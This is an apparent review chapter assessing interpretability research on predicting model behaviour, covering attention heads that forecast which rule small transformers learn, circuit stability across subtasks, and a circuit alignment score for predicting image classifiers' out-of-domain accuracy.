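All these methods predict whether an answer will be right. If loading is low on "forty-four plus twenty-two", we can expect a wrong answer, but we can't tell whether it will be 64, 22 or something else. In the Mary-and-John task, a wrong answer is almost certainly the other name, but few tasks have only two plausible answers. The methods are even less informative about open-ended requests, where there may be no right answer to predict.

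In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could predict how editing a prompt would affect another model's behaviour. They collected cases where a model had done something unexpected, such as making a coding error, and proposed an edit to the prompt. For the coding error, the edit might rename some misleading parameters. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour, and the researchers then ran the edited prompt to check.

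Some predictors read the transcript and could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder. None of them did better than a predictor that only read the transcript. The tools nearly always detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were usually visible in the transcript already. The tools almost never showed whether the feature caused the behaviour.

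A circuit is supposed to supply that causal link, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test circuits. Tracing one for each of thousands of unexpected behaviours would take a lot of work, and in this setting researchers could simply run the edited prompt instead.

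## Predicting which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar data

A model that fails on unusual inputs may have learned a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one its developers wanted. If both rules give the same answers on everything the developers test, accuracy can't show which one the model learned. Counterfactual simulation and circuit loading don't show this either, because they assess one answer at a time.

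Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small models on data that fitted two rules equally well. They then examined each model on familiar data only and tried to predict which rule it would follow on inputs where the rules disagreed.

### Counting brackets or matching them

In the main experiment, 270 transformers learned to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string with n symbols. A model could learn either of two rules:

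- Under the counting rule, a string is valid if o(n) = c(n), so it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Under the nesting rule, a valid string must also have o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so no bracket closes before one has opened.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models got at least 99% of new strings of this kind right. The researchers then tested them on strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(()":

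| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The running total ends at 0, so the string is valid under the counting rule, but it drops to −1 at position 3, which makes the string invalid under the nesting rule. A model that always follows the nesting rule labels all such strings invalid and scores 100%, while a model that only counts labels them valid and scores 0%.

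The models differed in number of layers and heads, weight decay, starting weights and the order of training data. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 scored exactly 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Li and colleagues argue that models fall into distinct groups rather than along a continuum, but only three models followed the nesting rule on every test string, and many three-layer models were in between.

Eighteen one-layer models instead labelled an unfamiliar string valid if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others. Someone who traced a circuit using only familiar strings could easily miss this rule.

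### Attention patterns that predict the rule

A model answers at a marker after the last bracket, so the researchers looked at where each head attended from that marker. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening brackets up to that point. In the example, only position 3 is a violation.

A head tracks violations in a string if there is some level of attention that separates the violations from all the other positions. If a head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, the researchers called it hierarchical. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

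- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to violations. In the example, it would attend mostly to position 3.
- A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last position is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't. In the example, it would attend to every position except the third.

A model that only counts does not need the position of a violation, so a hierarchical head should indicate that a model has learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings by the nesting rule. However, only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so this sign misses some of them.

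The researchers also compared three ways of predicting which rule a model would follow, using models held back from the analysis. One used the hierarchical heads, another used general statistics about attention, and the third used only the training settings (layers, heads and weight decay). The table gives the AUC-ROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Other models with the same settings available | No other models with the same layers and weight decay |
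|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already tested similar models, there is little reason to look inside a new one, because its settings predict the rule better than its heads do. When the combination of settings is unfamiliar, the heads still help predict the rule, but the settings are almost useless. Part of the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 probably comes from the choice of models. The first test included one-layer models, which are easy to predict because they never have hierarchical heads and never learn the nesting rule. The second test excluded them because it could only use combinations in which some models learned the rule and others didn't.

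The researchers repeated the experiment with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each, which learned to turn English statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. In "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", these are the same word, "does", so both rules give the same question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

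Here the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The reported figures imply that about 45 of those 59 favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about eight of the 20 without one. Models with the head were therefore more likely to favour the main-clause rule, but this forecast was much less reliable than the one for brackets.

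Why this sign works is also a little puzzling. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary always comes first, so a head that picks out the first auxiliary would also qualify, even though it would be more useful to a model following the wrong rule.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket models depend on these attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. If the patterns implement the nesting rule, this change should make the models follow it less often.

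When the researchers changed these heads, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The results were similar when they changed one head at a time or replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. A sign-matching head can therefore be good evidence that a model follows the nesting rule, even while making the model worse at following it.

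A plausible reason for this is that all the unfamiliar strings end with a total of 0, so the last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head then attends to everything except the evidence that the string is invalid. The researchers suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The result applies only to heads classified by what they do on unfamiliar strings. To make a forecast, researchers have to classify heads on familiar strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching there became violation-detecting on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers used the classification from familiar strings, flattening attention tended to make models with either type of head follow the nesting rule less. So the heads used for the forecast may have supported the rule more often than the result suggests.

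In the question models, by contrast, the predictive heads seemed to make no difference. Ablating them changed the average score on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models still got every familiar sentence right.

Flattening attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings a lot. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, though a strong correlation would have been hard to find with so little change on familiar strings. Even so, a researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

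This is a problem for most of the circuits described so far, since researchers usually use the same kind of prompts to find a circuit and to test whether it is necessary. Li and colleagues suspect that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. GPT-2 Small has such backups for the Mary-and-John task.

### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Li and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to instrumentalism, the view that the aim of a scientific theory is to predict what we observe. Realists, by contrast, hold that the entities in a good theory, such as quarks, really exist. An instrumentalist can describe a model as having learned hierarchical structure if that description predicts what the model does, whether or not any particular head carries out the rule. Other sciences often rely on correlations like this. For instance, red hair is linked to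 how people respond to painkillers, though nobody thinks the hair itself affects the drug.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes a similar approach, modelled on medical biomarkers. It looks for measurements of a whole network that indicate how well the network will perform later, and argues that it has been hard to get such predictions by reverse-engineering circuits.

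A correlation can stop holding without warning. A doctor who relied on hair colour to predict pain would be misled by a patient with dyed hair, and would need to know why hair colour and pain are linked to foresee the mistake. Similarly, a link between hierarchical heads and the nesting rule might not hold in a much larger model, or in one trained by a different method. The forecast from training settings, for example, went from the best of the three to barely better than guessing when the settings were new.

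Knowing the mechanism may not protect against this, because a mechanism studied only on familiar data can change too, as the sign-matching heads did. I would not assume that either kind of evidence is safe. Huang and colleagues' results with counterfactual simulation give the causal approach some support, but they involved one model and single answers.

This method is also hard to apply to a very large model. The researchers got the idea for hierarchical heads by thinking about the task, but they had to test many models on unfamiliar strings to find out how reliable the sign was. Training hundreds of models takes little compute when they are this small. A developer with one very large model doesn't have many others like it to compare, and usually doesn't know which two rules to tell apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

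### Circuit stability

A different idea is that a model will generalise well if it solves every version of a task in the same way. A model that has learned a separate method for each length of sum will have no method for a new length. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, a 2025 paper by Alan Sun, turns this idea into a measurement.

Sun gives every connection e in the model a score instead of deciding which connections are in the circuit:

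c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

Here L measures how far the output is from the right answer, so c(e) is how much worse the output gets when the connection is removed. The full set of scores is called a soft circuit. It avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but in practice the scores are estimated with a version of attribution patching.

The next step is to divide the task into subtasks, such as sums with different numbers of digits, and find a soft circuit for each. K(c_s, c_t) is the rank correlation between the soft circuits for subtasks s and t. It is 1 if both rank the connections in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if

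min over divisions of the task [average of K(c_s, c_t)] > ε

where the average gives more weight to subtasks that come up more often. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if their own K is at least α.

#### Sums of different lengths

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on addition with one to eight digits in each number, which gave 64 subtasks. Linking every pair of subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced roughly five families: sums of numbers with the same length, sums of numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, and sums with a longer first number, a longer second number, or a single-digit second number.

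A model that understands addition should treat 6 + 14 and 14 + 6 alike, so the separate families for sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second number suggest that Gemma doesn't. Its accuracy often fits this. It got 70% of sums right when a six-digit number came first and a two-digit number second, but 47% when the order was reversed. Gemma also did better at adding two seven-digit numbers (48%) than at adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one (22%). Different circuits for these two kinds of sum could explain why the first kind was easier despite being longer.

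However, subtasks with different circuits sometimes had similar accuracy. With eight digits and three digits, Gemma scored 34% in one order and 33% in the other, although these two subtasks also belong to different families.

Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. For numbers of equal length, a simple curve matched the eight accuracies with an R² above 0.99. But Sun fitted the curve to those same accuracies, so this isn't a forecast. Fitting it to the shorter sums and checking it on the longer ones would have been a better test.

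#### Logic and sports

The second case study tested phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions. If the only operator is "not", adding brackets never changes the answer, so a good model should use the same circuit with and without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and its performance fell by 40% when the expressions had brackets.

When an expression contains both "and" and "not", brackets can change its value. "Not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for expressions with brackets, but this time its performance was much more stable.

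Different circuits therefore accompanied failure in one case and success in the other. Sun argues that circuits should differ only where the task requires it. This is reasonable, but a researcher then has to know how the task should be solved before she can tell whether different circuits are a bad sign.

In the third task, the models judged whether statements about sport were plausible. "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla was a soccer player. With chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B were both more accurate and their circuits were significantly more stable.

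Sun suggests that writing out the steps helps a model break a problem down and reuse the same parts for each step. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The subtasks were five random portions of the dataset, so stability measured how much circuits varied between similar sets of questions, not between different kinds of question. The soft circuits also covered the model's whole response, and a long written explanation contains a lot of ordinary prose, which could make circuits look alike even if the reasoning differed.

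A more basic limitation of all three case studies is that finding a subtask's circuit requires examples with the right answers. To get the soft circuit for eight-digit sums, for instance, a researcher needs eight-digit sums with their answers, and she could use those to measure the model's accuracy directly. Li and colleagues used only familiar data for their forecast, which is harder and more useful. Circuit stability is better at explaining why accuracy varies between subtasks than at predicting accuracy on a subtask nobody has tried.

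### Ranking image models by their circuits

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) also measured whether circuits stay the same as the data change, but used no data from the domain they wanted to predict. They studied image classifiers, so their results may not carry over to language models.

One of their datasets, PACS, has seven classes of object, including dogs, horses and guitars, in four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers train a model on three domains and test it on the fourth. For each training domain, they find one circuit per class, such as a circuit for dogs in photos and another for dogs in cartoons. They compare the circuits from each pair of domains with a graph kernel, which measures how similar two networks of connections are on a scale from 0 to 1.

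Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

CAS = (1/c) Σ_i S_ii − (1/(c(c−1))) Σ_(i≠j) S_ij

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Suppose the only classes are dogs and horses. If the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two horse circuits 0.7, and the dog–horse pairs 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The score falls if the model recognises dogs differently in photos and cartoons, or if its circuits for dogs and horses become more similar.

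The researchers calculated the score for 48 models, which combined four architectures, four training methods and three types of regularisation. They then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy on the unseen domain:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen PACS domain |
|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 |
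| CKA, the best measure based on activations | 0.58 |
| SVCCA, another activation measure | 0.23 |
| RSA, another activation measure | 0.14 |

Banerjee and colleagues emphasise the gap between 0.88 and 0.58. But they write in one part of the paper that they calculated CKA from the final activations, and in another that they calculated it from the circuits, so it is hard to know how fair that comparison is. Ordinary accuracy on the training domains is a stronger baseline, and any developer would already have it. The score still beat it on two larger datasets, by 0.82 to 0.68 on Office-Home and 0.79 to 0.62 on DomainNet.

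Two checks support the result. Circuits from different samples of the same PACS domain differed by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.50 for circuits from different domains, so most of the difference between domains wasn't noise from the extraction method. The score also ranked architectures well when the training method was fixed, so it wasn't only separating good training methods from bad ones.

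On PACS, the researchers kept 30 neurons per layer, which gave the highest correlation (0.88). Other settings gave between 0.71 and 0.87. The researchers justify their choice partly by showing that adding more neurons improved the circuits' accuracy very little, but 0.88 is still probably a little high.

#### What the ranking theorem assumes

Banerjee and colleagues also prove a theorem, and describe the score as the first "provably consistent" predictor that needs no data from the target domain. The theorem is about what happens when a researcher estimates the score from M randomly chosen domains. Take two models and let m be the true average difference between their scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. The probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order is then at most

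σ² / (M · m²)

This bound shrinks as the number of domains grows, but it can be very loose. If m is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the bound is 0.04 with 100 domains but 1.33 with three, as in PACS. A bound of 1.33 is uninformative because no probability can be above 1.

More importantly, the bound only covers ranking models by their true Circuit Alignment Scores. To extend it to ranking by accuracy, the researchers assume that if one model is more accurate across domains than another, it also has a higher true score. This assumes the link between circuits and generalisation that we would want a theorem to prove.

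Banerjee and colleagues support the assumption by arguing that if a model is perfectly accurate in every domain, its circuits for each class should have a lot in common across domains. For imperfect models, they rely on the observed correlation of 0.88, which is high but would be 1 if the assumption held exactly and the scores were accurate. They say that the assumption holds approximately, and that mistakes mostly involve models with similar accuracy. The evidence that the score works therefore comes from the experiment, and the theorem adds little.

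#### The data it needs

Finding the circuits takes labelled images, although the paper describes the score as a prediction from a model's weights alone. The researchers switch off one part of the model at a time and measure the effect on images of each class, so they need examples of every class in every training domain.

They also need several training domains. With only one, there is nothing to compare, and the correlation with accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. The models were standard image networks whose original weights stayed fixed, with small trainable layers added. The circuits consist mostly of neurons in those added layers, which a model trained in the usual way doesn't have.

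The Circuit Alignment Score needs no images from the new domain, whereas the two circuit-based measures in *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) use unlabelled images from it. Banerjee and colleagues compared them on vision transformers. On PACS, the better *Inside-Out* measure had a correlation of 0.98, against 0.91 for the Circuit Alignment Score, but it also needed validation data from unfamiliar domains for calibration. On DomainNet, the Circuit Alignment Score did better, with 0.74 against 0.70. For a developer who already has images from the new domain, the better method may therefore depend on the dataset.
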